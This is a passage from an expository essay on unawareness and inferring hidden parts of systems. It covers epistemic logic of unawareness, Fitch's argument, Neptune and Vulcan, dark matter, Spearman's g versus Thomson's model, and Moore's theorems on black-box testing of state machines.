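5. By steps 3 and 4, there is something that holds in every state and that he does not know. This contradicts Necessitation.

So there is no state in which he is unaware of E. Since E could have been any event, he is never unaware of anything. Dekel and his colleagues also tried replacing Necessitation with *Monotonicity*, the condition that if one event implies another, anyone who knows the first knows the second. If the man is unaware of anything, then by step 5 he does not know Ω. But every event implies Ω, so if he knew any event he would also know Ω. He therefore knows nothing.

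Earlier writers had hoped to represent unawareness just by dropping the assumption that people always know what they do not know. Dekel and his colleagues use a story about Dr Watson to show what goes wrong. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs. If Watson hears barking or howling, he draws the right conclusion. If the night is silent, he does not infer that there was no intruder, and he still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, an intruding dog, or no intruder. He then does not know that there is a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, because he has not ruled out the state in which he would know. He therefore looks unaware of a human intruder, even though he considers one possible.

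But Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in the state with no intruder. In a state space, events that hold in the same states are the same event, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "there is no intruder" are one event. Watson never knows that there is no intruder, and in every state he knows that he does not know it, so he is aware of that event. The model therefore implies that he is aware of his own unawareness of an intruder.

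Dekel and his colleagues think the problem arises because each state serves as both the analyst's and the man's description of how the world might be. The man's descriptions should not mention the regulations, as the analyst's do. The researchers suggest adding subjective states in which "the regulations forbid the driveway" is neither true nor false.

Fritz and Lederman reply that the proof assumes too much, even about ordinary states. To model rational people who doubt one another's rationality, an analyst must include states in which they are irrational, even though she does not predict that anyone will be irrational. She could likewise require the three conditions only in the states she means to describe, and not in those she includes only to represent what people consider possible. The proof then fails at step 4, which requires KU introspection to hold in every state.

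Holliday instead gives up Plausibility, or at least weakens it. In his example, an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding this by fraud. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, and he does not know that he does not know it. Some economists define unawareness as those two failures together, which would make him unaware of the possibility that the firm is profitable, even though he is confident that it is. He may instead be unaware of that kind of fraud.

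These replies seem right as far as they go. The theorem shows that an analyst cannot describe a person as both fully understanding the state space and unaware of part of it. It does not show that unawareness is impossible or that nobody can model it.

### Knowledge plus awareness

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published another approach ten years before the theorem. They gave each person, in each state, a list of the sentences she is aware of. She has *implicit* knowledge of whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. She has *explicit* knowledge of a sentence if she knows it implicitly and it is on her list.

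The man with the driveway implicitly knows that the regulations either forbid it or do not, since this is true in every state. He does not know it explicitly, because the regulations are not on his list. Necessitation therefore fails for explicit knowledge, and the proof no longer works. The lists contain sentences rather than events, so he can be aware of "It is raining or it is not" without being aware of the sentence about the regulations, even though both hold in the same states.

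Fagin and Halpern's definition sometimes attributes explicit knowledge to people who lack it. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, imagine two students taking a geometry exam. Both have implicit knowledge of every fact they need to show that angle *x* is 30 degrees. One of them gets stuck halfway because she is unaware of the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. But the exam question is "Is angle *x* 30 degrees?", so she is aware of the proposition that it is. Since that proposition follows from things she knows implicitly, the definition counts it as part of her explicit knowledge.

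Kubono and Tojo fix this by counting two worlds as indistinguishable to her if they differ only in propositions she is unaware of. She therefore cannot tell the actual world from one in which the missing step of the proof is false, and she cannot rule out, from that world, one in which the angle is not 30 degrees. Explicitly knowing the answer requires ruling out every world at the end of such a chain, so she does not explicitly know it. Without a correction like this, a person could count as knowing that her list of a system's parts is complete merely because somebody had asked her whether it was, provided that its completeness followed from facts she had never considered.

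### Knowing that something is missing

Fagin and Halpern's logic has no way to express the thought that there is something one has not thought of. In 2006 Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, added the phrases "for every sentence" and "there is a sentence". Write A for "she is aware of" and X for "she explicitly knows that". There are then two claims to compare:

X∃x ¬Ax: she explicitly knows that there is something she is not aware of.

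∃x X¬Ax: there is something of which she explicitly knows that she is not aware of it.

The two formulas differ in scope, just as knowing that there is a thief differs from knowing of someone that he is a thief in the accountant's case. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a physician who sends a patient to a cancer specialist. She knows that there are things that could help the patient that the specialist is aware of and she is not. The first formula is true of her, but the second cannot be because, as Halpern and Rêgo remark, if she knew which thing it was, she would be aware of it.

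The formal argument uses the common assumption that a person is aware of a sentence exactly when she is aware of every basic proposition in it. Suppose the physician explicitly knows that she is unaware of the proposition that a certain drug shrinks the tumour. She must be aware of the sentence she knows, and therefore of the proposition about the drug. But whatever she knows is true, so she is also unaware of that proposition, which is a contradiction.

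The accountant was better off, since new evidence could show her who the thief was. The physician can learn about the drug, but then it is no longer an example of something she is unaware of. She can only say that she was unaware of it yesterday. The specialist, however, can know today that the physician is unaware of that drug. In another of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, a broker is aware that Amazon is about to announce a huge rise in earnings and knows that his client is not. The client knows only that he has missed something the broker is aware of.

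Fritz and Lederman get the same result without lists of sentences, in a model with four states. In state 1, a woman considers all four states possible. She always lacks the concepts to draw some distinction, but which one varies:

| State | Distinctions she cannot draw |
|---|---|
| 1 | any among 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | between 3 and 4 |
| 3 | between 2 and 4 |
| 4 | between 2 and 3 |

She lacks some distinction in each of the four states, so in state 1 she knows that she lacks one. But she does not lack the same distinction in all four, so there is no particular distinction that she knows she lacks. The theft had the same pattern, because every situation that fitted the evidence had a thief, but the thief was not the same person in all of them.

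### Being unsure whether anything is missing

The physician is sure that there are things she has not thought of, but most people who draw up a list do not know whether they have overlooked anything. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, reported that their first logic could not represent someone who is unsure whether she is aware of everything.

This follows because, in this logic, all worlds share one language and a person is aware of the same sentences in every world she considers possible. She is aware of everything exactly when those sentences make up the whole language, so she is aware of everything either in all of those worlds or in none of them. She therefore knows whether she is aware of everything.

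Their solution, which Board and Chung found independently, was to give each world its own language. Suppose that Ashby's chemist has only one basic proposition, *p*: the rats' food contains enough protein. He considers two worlds possible and cannot tell which he is in:

| World | Basic propositions in its language | Those he is aware of | Is he aware of everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | *p* | *p* | yes |
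| *t* | *p*, *q* | *p* | no |

Here *q* might be the proposition that the food contains enough of some vitamin. In world *s* the chemist has overlooked nothing, and in world *t* he has overlooked *q*. He cannot rule out either world, so he does not know whether he is aware of everything.

The chemist can consider possible a world whose language contains a proposition *q* that he has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo explain that *q* is only a label, so nothing the chemist knows would change if the analyst wrote *r* instead. The number of labels does matter, because a world with two overlooked propositions differs from a world with one. The chemist can also have partial information about what he has overlooked, for instance that a colleague knows it to be true. Halpern and Rêgo add that someone may eventually have enough of this information to communicate about the thing, and that people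 tend to invent a name for it at that point. The village doctor who spoke of "the contagion" before anyone had seen a bacterium had roughly reached this stage.

The chemist's awareness is the same in both worlds. He finds *p* in *s* and *p* in *t*, so he cannot learn which world he is in by examining his concepts, however carefully. To know that his concepts are complete, he would need a reason from outside them to rule out every world with a richer language. People sometimes have such a reason. A chess player knows that she has not overlooked a seventh kind of piece because the rules define only six, but the chemist has no such rules for what food may contain.

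Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues for the stronger claim that a rational agent can never know whether she knows everything. Rathke's model drops Necessitation, so there may be gap states, in which the agent does not know even Ω, the event that holds in every state. She can never know that she is in a gap state. Since whatever she knows is true, she would have to be in one to know it, but by Monotonicity she would then also know Ω, and so would not be in one. Rathke concludes that she cannot tell whether there are any gap states, because she learns nothing from introspection in either case.

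The proof is correct, but these gaps are extreme. By Monotonicity, an agent who knows anything knows Ω, so in a gap state she knows nothing and, unsurprisingly, does not know she is in one. The theorem does not apply to the physician, who knows a great deal but is still unaware of something. The step to the conclusion is also doubtful, because if there are no gap states, "she knows Ω" holds in every state, and she does know that. The chemist's two worlds are a better guide, because there he can be ignorant of one thing without being ignorant of everything.

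### Fitch's argument

Even if everyone has all the concepts they need, a general claim can be knowable while all its instances are unknowable. The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that shows this. Suppose *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows. Nobody could know that *p* is such a truth, because knowing this would require knowing *p*.

1. Suppose someone knows that *p* is true and that nobody ever knows *p*.
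2. Then she knows *p*.
3. What she knows is true, so nobody ever knows *p*, which contradicts line 2.

Nobody can know of a particular truth that nobody ever knows it, but we can easily know that such truths exist. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died. Nobody counted them, and nobody ever will. Therefore, either "the number was odd, and nobody ever knows it" or "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true.

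This resembles the short proof about √2^√2, which left two candidates without showing which was right. A harder theorem settled that question. Nothing could settle this one, because if somebody found out that the number was odd, it would no longer be true that nobody ever knows it.

Philosophers mostly discuss the argument because it threatens the view that every truth is knowable. If that view were correct, there could be no truths that nobody ever knows. Its defenders have tried restricting it or changing the logic, but few people dispute the three lines.

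Still, the physician's case is more severe than Fitch's, because she cannot even guess what she is unaware of. In Fitch's case, anyone can guess that Caesar had an odd number of hairs and that nobody will ever know it, and the guess has a fair chance of being right.

### What could count as evidence

The physician relies on other people for evidence of gaps in her knowledge. She knows that specialists train for years in a subject she has barely studied, and she may have seen their patients recover. This is good evidence, but only of gaps that somebody else has already filled. A specialist at the edge of her field lacks this kind of evidence because she has nobody to refer patients to.

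She might look to her own past. She has often learned of things she had never thought of, and each time she found that her earlier concepts had been incomplete. Rathke points out that she cannot tell from such a discovery whether anything is still missing, since she may have just learned the last thing there was to learn. She needs an inductive argument to infer a present gap from past ones.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave such an argument for science as a whole in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals. This method is reliable only if the candidates included the truth or something close to it. Stanford argued that they repeatedly did not, because nobody had thought of the right theory. Charles Darwin, for example, proposed in 1868 that all parts of the body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs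 and carry the parents' features to the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had grown from the same line of hereditary material. That idea fitted Darwin's evidence as well as his own theory did. Stanford described similar oversights by the later theorists Francis Galton and August Weismann, and concluded that today's scientists are probably also overlooking serious alternatives to their most fundamental theories.

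Michael Devitt objected that scientific methods have improved, so scientists' failures in the nineteenth century are weak evidence of their chances now. Stanford has since argued that peer review, professional careers and large research grants may have made scientists less adventurous. Anjan Chakravartty objected instead that replacements nobody has conceived do us little harm if we trust only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive when another replaces it.

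Chakravartty disputes only how much unconceived alternatives matter, so he could be entirely right and they would still exist. Devitt's objection makes their existence less probable, but it is hard to say by how much. The historical record includes only alternatives that someone eventually thought of, and it lacks the repeated draws from one population that statisticians use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Stanford's cases make it reasonable to expect that some fundamental theories have rivals nobody has thought of, but they do not show which theories those are.

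Failed predictions give more direct evidence. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent who has several causal models in mind and is not sure which is true. She may accept a worse result today to find out. If she observes something that none of her models allows, she abandons them for new ones. In the basic version of the theory, she is then certain that the truth is among the new models, however many times this has happened before. The paper also describes an agent who learns some humility and allows that her current models may not include the true one. She cannot give each missing model a small probability, as she would if she were merely uncertain, because she does not know what the missing models are.

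For an agent like this, an observation that fits none of her current models is stronger evidence than any number of past surprises, because it counts against the list she has now. The two rats gave Ashby's chemist such evidence against his five categories, provided that he had weighed the food correctly and the sick rat had not been ill from the start.

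## Inferring hidden parts from behaviour

Like Ashby's chemist, anyone who infers a hidden part from a system's behaviour must assume something else about the system, and this is easy to forget when the inference succeeds. Astronomers found Neptune using the same reasoning that led them to infer a planet that does not exist.

People infer that a system has hidden parts when it responds differently to the same treatment, when its known parts do not account for everything it does, or when several measurements of it rise and fall together.

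### A lamp that lights on every third press

An experimenter has a sealed box with a button and a lamp. The lamp stays dark on the first and second presses and lights on the third, and then the pattern repeats. Identical presses gave different results, so if nothing outside the box changed, something inside it must have. A system's *state* is the internal condition that, together with the next input, determines what the system does next. This box must have more than one state.

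She can also work out a minimum number of states:

| Presses so far | Next press | The press after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark |
| 1 | dark | lit |
| 2 | lit | dark |

Two presses from the same state would always give the same results. Her first two presses both leave the lamp dark, but after the first press, the next two give dark and then lit, so the box is in a different state after one press than after none. The state after two presses differs from both, because the next press lights the lamp. Three presses are therefore enough for her to prove that the box has at least three states.

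Further presses can raise this minimum but never lower it. Suppose the lamp lights on schedule up to the 27th press, then stays dark on the 28th, 29th and 30th. There had never been three dark presses in a row before, so the box must have been in a new state just before the 28th press. It also cannot have repeated a state earlier, because a deterministic box that returns to an old state repeats the same loop forever and never reaches a new one. It was therefore in a different state before each of the first 28 presses, and one missing light has raised the minimum from 3 to 28. No number of regular presses could have ruled out this break in the pattern.

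John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a general version of this result in 1957. For any deterministic machine that answers yes or no after each sequence of inputs, two sequences belong to the same group if the machine gives the same answer after both and continues to do so whenever the same inputs are added to each. The smallest machine with this behaviour has exactly as many states as there are groups. For example, a machine that reads a binary number digit by digit and lights up when the number so far is divisible by 3 needs three states, one for each possible remainder. Applying the theorem in full requires knowing how the machine would respond to every sequence, but an experimenter only ever knows how it responded to some.

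The number of states does not determine the number of parts. The box's three states could come from a single wheel with three notches, or from two on/off switches that use three of their four combinations. If the experimenter assumes that every part has just two positions, she can work out a minimum number of parts from her minimum number of states: three states need at least two parts, and 28 states need at least five, because four switches have only 16 combinations. Without an assumption like that, a single wheel with enough notches could account for all the states. *Decompositional equivalence* (Fields, 2018) makes the more general point that an observer who sees only a box's outward behaviour gets no information about where the boundaries between its parts lie.

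People can easily mistake a state for a thing. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. He can't make sense of this until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. Ashby warns that someone who says the dog "has" a memory may think of the memory as something like a patch of black hair, and start looking for it.

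### What the experimenter took for granted

She assumed that the box was deterministic. Suppose instead that the lamp lights at random, with a probability of one third at each press, so that the box needs only one state. Its chance of producing dark, dark, lit four times in a row is (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3)⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. After twelve presses she has good reason to think that something is keeping count, but she no longer has a proof.

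She also assumed that she had noticed every input. Perhaps she presses the button every twenty minutes, and a timer elsewhere in the building supplies current to the lamp for only a few minutes each hour. She could test this by pressing more often, but only if the possibility occurred to her.

This premise failed in the case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who answered sums by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. Many spectators concluded that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually went wrong when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners made small, involuntary movements when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped when he saw them. The spectators had correctly inferred that someone was doing the sums, but it was the questioner.

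Her least obvious assumption was that she had been pressing the same box's button all along. If someone swapped the box between presses, each box could have a single state. Fields (2018), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, gives the example of an observer who has only a Geiger counter. It typically reads 3 when he is one metre from a certain cobalt source, and also when he is two metres from a caesium source four times as active. He cannot tell from his readings whether he has met one source or two. On this argument, no finite record can show that all its entries came from the same thing. Scientists have sometimes reported surprising phenomena that were really caused by undetected changes in their apparatus.

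If there is a timer or a person swapping the boxes, the experimenter can keep her conclusion by including the timer or the person in the system. The box and the timer together have at least three states, as do the boxes and the person swapping them. Something was keeping count, though not where she thought. If the lamp is random, there may be no hidden part to find.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. They had already allowed for the pull of the Sun and the known planets, so the difference between the predicted and observed positions remained unexplained.

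A remainder can have several causes. *Towards Strong AI* (2024) includes errors of observation among the rival explanations in this case. The law might also have been wrong at that distance from the Sun, or the astronomers might have miscalculated. Jupiter and Saturn had once seemed to move irregularly too. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts how Pierre-Simon Laplace explained their motion within Newton's theory, so no new planet or law was needed.

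Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They had to work back from the disturbance in Uranus's motion to the planet causing it. This is harder than calculating how a given planet would disturb another, because a heavy planet far away can have much the same effect as a lighter one closer in.

They therefore also had to assume a distance, and both used the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb that puts successive planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It gives 19.6 for Uranus, close to the true figure of 19.2, and 38.8 for the next planet. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest pointed a telescope in Berlin at the place Le Verrier had calculated. They found the planet within one degree of it (*The History of Astrometry*, 2012).

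Neptune is only about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Le Verrier and Adams had both predicted a planet that was too distant and too heavy, but the two errors partly cancelled. They correctly inferred that a planet existed and got its direction roughly right, though they were wrong about much of the rest.

In 1859 Le Verrier found a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit as well. Its perihelion, the point in the orbit closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun, and it was moving faster than Newton's law predicted. *General relativity and cosmology* (2015) gives the excess as 38 arcseconds per century, or about a hundredth of a degree.

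Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, as *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) notes, a belt of smaller bodies, since the unexplained part of Mercury's motion was not enough to determine how many bodies there were. An observer named Lescarbault announced that he had seen the planet, and the press called it Vulcan. Le Verrier admitted that the object Lescarbault described was not massive enough to explain Mercury's motion, but he continued to believe in Vulcan until he died in 1877. Later sightings were sporadic, and nobody could confirm them.

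Other astronomers changed the law instead. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2. Asaph Hall pointed out in 1894 that a power of 2.00000016 would account for Mercury's extra advance. Hall had no independent reason to choose that number, and later work on the Moon's orbit ruled out even so small a change. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity, which he had not designed to fit Mercury, predicts an extra advance of about the right size without a hidden planet.

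Le Verrier reasoned no worse about Mercury than about Uranus. He used the same argument both times, and in 1859 he had more reason to trust it because it had already led to the discovery of Neptune. Each time, the argument assumed that Newton's law was accurate enough in the region concerned. He could not have learned from the measurements of Mercury's orbit alone that this assumption was false there.

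*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) notes that the philosopher Karl Popper described the prediction of Neptune as an attempt to protect Newton's theory from refutation by adding a new hypothesis. Le Verrier's hypothesis specified where the planet should be, so Galle could have refuted it by pointing a telescope there and finding nothing. The proposal of a belt of small bodies was harder to refute, because a searcher who saw nothing might have missed them.

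### Dark matter

The orbits of stars in many spiral galaxies differ from Newtonian predictions based on visible matter by much more than Mercury's orbit does. By Newton's law, a star moving in a circle of radius *r* around the centre of a galaxy has a speed *v* given by *v*² = *GM*/*r*, where *M* is the mass inside the circle and *G* is a constant. In the outer parts of many spiral galaxies, *v* stays roughly the same as *r* increases, so *M* must grow roughly in proportion to *r*. Most of the light comes from near the centre. If most of the mass were there too, a star four times as far out would move half as fast. There must therefore be a great deal of mass where astronomers see little light.

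The evidence extends beyond single galaxies. In the 1930s Fritz Zwicky concluded that clusters of galaxies must contain invisible matter to supply enough gravity to hold them together, and called it *dunkle Materie*, dark matter. *Phenomenological Aspects of Axion-Like Particles in Cosmology and Astrophysics* (2022) describes evidence on every scale from the smallest galaxies to the universe as a whole. The most precise estimate of the amount comes from the Planck satellite's measurements of the faint radiation left over from the early universe. From these, researchers estimate that dark matter has a little over five times the mass of all ordinary matter, with an uncertainty of about 1% in the amount of dark matter.

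So physicists have a good estimate of how much dark matter there is, but they do not know what it is made of. According to *The Dark Side of the Universe* (2021), the term "dark matter" for about a century meant ordinary matter too faint to see, such as dim stars or meteors. Most physicists now think it is some unknown kind of particle.

The figure depends on the law of gravity being right. In 1983 the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law instead, in a theory called modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. Let *g* be the acceleration that Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. Milgrom suggested that where *g* is far below a certain constant *a*₀, the real acceleration is √(*g a*₀), which is larger. The constant is tiny, roughly an eighty-billionth of the acceleration of a falling apple. Far from the centre of a galaxy, *g* = *GM*/*r*², where *M* is now just the visible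 mass. A star moving in a circle has an acceleration of *v*²/*r*, so

*v*²/*r* = √(*GM a*₀)/*r*, and therefore *v*⁴ = *GM a*₀.

The radius has dropped out, so all the outer stars move at the same speed, without any hidden matter.

A flat curve of speeds therefore cannot settle the question, just as Mercury's perihelion could not. *The Dark Side of the Universe* asks whether dark matter will turn out like Neptune or like Vulcan. *Dark Matter* (2024), a review of the field, makes the same comparison and says that most of the community works on the assumption that extra matter exists.

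Unseen matter seems the more likely explanation, mainly because the evidence for it comes from several places. Milgrom's law works well for single galaxies, but it does not remove the whole discrepancy in clusters, so its supporters also have to assume some unseen matter there. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other, and the hot gas that makes up most of their ordinary matter has lagged behind the galaxies. The cluster bends light from more distant objects most strongly around the galaxies, as expected if most of its mass is something that passed through without colliding. This is hard to explain if visible matter is the only source of gravity, though a more elaborate change to the law of gravity might still account for it.

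Nobody had detected dark matter directly when *Dark Matter* appeared. In 2025 the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, which looks for dark matter particles striking a tank of liquid xenon deep underground, reported no sign of them in 280 days of data. That rules out some candidate particles but not dark matter itself, which might hardly interact with xenon at all.

Some astronomers have looked for a direct test of Milgrom's law in pairs of stars that orbit each other at very great distances. The stars' accelerations are low enough for the law's predictions to differ from Newton's, and the region is too small for dark matter to have much effect. Using data from the Gaia satellite, Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that such stars move faster than Newton's law allows. Indranil Banik and colleagues also used Gaia data but found that the stars obey Newton's law. As of 2025, the two sides still disagreed about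 how to select the pairs and how to allow for unseen third stars. An unseen third star is itself a hidden part, so even this test requires an assumption about what else is in the system.

### One factor or thousands

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a single hidden cause, general intelligence, which he called *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same pattern in many sets of tests and many populations. A single weighted total of the scores typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between people.

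A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It does not show why they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of children who play violent video games and are aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may seek out such games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

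Spearman found that four tests can support a stronger argument than two. Suppose that each person's score on a test depends partly on *g* and partly on something specific to that test. The *loading* of a test measures how strongly its scores depend on *g*. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give these correlations:

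| | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 | | | 0.30 |

There are three ways to divide four tests into two pairs. For each, multiply the correlations within the two pairs:

- Tests 1 and 2, tests 3 and 4: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- Tests 1 and 3, tests 2 and 4: 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- Tests 1 and 4, tests 2 and 3: 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

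The products are equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Checking whether they agree, within sampling error, is called the *tetrad test*. It uses only the correlations, so an investigator can carry it out without knowing the loadings. She can then calculate the loadings from the correlations. For test 1, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8.

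Scores can fail this check, so passing it is informative. If tests 1 and 2 both used difficult vocabulary, their correlation might rise from 0.56 to 0.70. The first product would then be 0.21 while the other two stayed at 0.168, so a single common factor could not explain the scores.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores can pass without any general factor. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small, independent elements, and that people vary in how good each of theirs is. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and a person's score is the total for the elements selected. Say that test 1 uses 6,400 elements and test 2 uses 4,900. Since test 1 uses 64% of all the elements, it should use about 64% of those in test 2, which is 3,136. When all the elements vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of their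 sizes:

3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

Spearman's model gave the same correlation. If tests 3 and 4 use 3,600 and 2,500 elements, the other five correlations also match, apart from small chance differences in selection. A test that uses a fraction *p* of the elements behaves as if it had a loading of √*p* on a general factor.

About 282 elements will be in all four tests by chance, but they are not *g*. If we removed them from every test, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 would fall only from 0.56 to about 0.54. The remaining correlation comes from elements that tests 1 and 2 share but at least one of the other tests does not use.

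Both models therefore have hidden parts and fit the correlations, but Spearman's has a single common part and Thomson's has thousands. To infer *g* from the tetrad test, Spearman had to assume that tests correlate only because they share one cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites other evidence in favour of *g*, including that it predicts school results, job performance and health. That makes *g* useful but doesn't show which model is correct, because on Thomson's account someone with many good elements would also do well at any job that draws on enough of them.

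Another reading of the scores is that *g* doesn't cause them. *A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) contrasts attributes that cause a set of measurements with attributes that consist of them. Its example of the second kind is socio-economic status, which consists of a person's education, job, neighbourhood and salary. Combining these four into one figure doesn't reveal a fifth thing behind them, and combining test scores into *g* may not reveal a hidden cause either.

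### When the missing item is not a part

A list of a system's parts is not enough to predict what it will do. Ashby pointed out that the same parts can be joined in different ways to make machines that behave differently, so an account of a system also has to include how its parts affect one another. If the account leads to a wrong prediction, the mistake may be in how it describes those effects. Vulcan's supporters already knew of all the bodies that mattered to Mercury's orbit, but they were wrong about how the Sun acts on a planet. Thomson similarly explained the correlations by how the tests overlap, not by an extra part that all of them use.

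Ashby's example is a rubber band. According to Ashby, physical chemists spent years looking for something in the rubber molecule that makes it contract, but there is no such thing. A single molecule does not spring back when stretched and released. In a rubber band, the molecules jostle one another, which forces most of them to take up less than their full length. He compares this to a fifty-foot rope laid out straight on a crowded beach, whose ends will be less than fifty feet apart after a few minutes. The chemists were right that their account of rubber lacked something, but they assumed it had to be inside the molecule.

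An investigator can move from "something is missing" to "a part is missing" only if she trusts the rest of her account, including its laws, its list of inputs and its assumptions about how the measurements relate. The puzzling behaviour can rarely justify that trust, because it is also compatible with a fault in any of these. It helps if the supposed part has another effect that she can check. Neptune disturbed the orbit of Uranus, but it also reflected sunlight, so Galle could see it without relying on Le Verrier's calculations. Psychologists have not agreed on a comparable way to observe *g* apart from test scores.

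Until there is such a check, the investigator can make a weaker claim. In 1859 Le Verrier could have said that either there was unseen matter near Mercury, or Newton's law was slightly wrong there, or someone had made a mistake in the observations or calculations. He would have been right, without knowing which of the three was true.

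## Why behaviour cannot show that there are no further parts

The experimenter whose lamp lit on every third press could prove that her box had at least three states, but no number of presses could prove that it had only three. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore proved that the same limit applies to every machine with finitely many states by showing how to build a second machine that would have given her the same results.

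### Moore's second theorem

Moore's machines work in steps. At each step the experimenter reads an output, which depends only on the machine's current state, and then gives an input, which moves the machine to its next state. An experiment of length *k* has *k* steps.

Moore's Theorem 2 shows that for any machine with *n* states and any experiment of length *k*, there is another machine, with *n*(*k* + 1) states, on which the experiment would have had the same outcome. A longer experiment could tell the two machines apart.

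The second machine consists of *k* + 1 copies of the first. Each input leads to the same state as in the first machine, but in the next copy, until the machine reaches the last copy and stays there. The first *k* copies keep the original outputs, and the last copy has different ones.

Take a bedside lamp with two states, off and on, and two inputs. Pressing the button switches the lamp over, and waiting leaves it as it is. The experimenter has time for three steps, so *n* is 2 and *k* is 3, and the imitation needs four copies, or eight states:

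| State | Lamp | After a press | After a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| off 1 | dark | on 2 | off 2 |
| on 1 | lit | off 2 | on 2 |
| off 2 | dark | on 3 | off 3 |
| on 2 | lit | off 3 | on 3 |
| off 3 | dark | on 4 | off 4 |
| on 3 | lit | off 4 | on 4 |
| off 4 | lit | on 4 | off 4 |
| on 4 | dark | off 4 | on 4 |

Suppose she starts with the lamp off and presses at every step. She reads dark, lit, dark from both the ordinary lamp and the imitation. After her third press the ordinary lamp is lit and the imitation is dark, but by then she has stopped looking. Her readings from the two lamps would also have matched for any other mixture of three presses and waits, because the imitation does not enter its fourth copy until the third input.

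One way to make the imitation is to put a four-position counter inside an ordinary lamp. Combining the lamp's two positions with the counter's four gives the eight states. The counter is a hidden part that affected nothing she saw.

A fourth step would expose this counter. But the same recipe with *k* = 4 gives a ten-state lamp that behaves properly for four steps, and so on. A longer experiment can rule out any one imitation, but no experiment rules out all of them. Testing a hundred identical lamps wouldn't help her either, since the recipe still works if *k* is the length of her longest run.

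This resembles the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to be like the past. But the imitation lamp follows one fixed table throughout. Even if the experimenter is certain that the rules will never change, she cannot tell from the outputs what they are.

### What a limit on size makes possible

Moore also showed how she could do better. If two machines each have at most *n* states, and some experiment can tell a state of one from a state of the other, then an experiment of 2*n* − 1 steps is enough to tell them apart (Theorem 7).

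To see why, we can pool the states of both machines, at most 2*n* in all, and sort them by output. This takes one step of an experiment and gives at least two groups, because if all the outputs were the same, nothing could ever tell the states apart. We then split any group whose members lead, on the same input, to states in different groups. Each round of splitting adds one step to the experiment. A round that splits nothing leaves the groups unchanged, so no later round will split anything either. Each useful round therefore adds at least one group, and going from at least two groups to at most 2*n* takes at most 2*n* − 2 useful rounds. With the first sorting, that makes at most 2*n* − 1 steps.

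For the bedside lamp, 2*n* − 1 is three. Suppose the experimenter knows that the device has at most two states, and can return it to its starting state whenever she likes. Three readings allow two inputs between them, so she tries press-press, press-wait, wait-press and wait-wait. If the device matches an ordinary lamp all four times, no experiment of any length will find a difference. Experiments this short are enough only because she knows that the device has too few states to contain a hidden counter.

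Engineers use this kind of reasoning when they want to check that a device they cannot open follows a specification. Like Moore, Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, note that no finite set of tests is enough without some further assumption. Testers therefore begin by choosing a *fault domain*, the set of devices they are willing to consider, which is usually all devices with at most *m* states. Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, calculate from the tests and the specification how many states a device must be allowed before the tests can miss a fault.

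In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a way to write a complete set of tests for this choice. A tester using their method brings the device to each state in the specification in turn, tries every sequence of up to *m* − *n* + 1 inputs from there, and then applies some further inputs that would tell the specification's states apart. Here *n* is the number of states in the specification, so *m* − *n* is the number of extra states the tester allows for. If there are *p* possible inputs, the number of tests is at most

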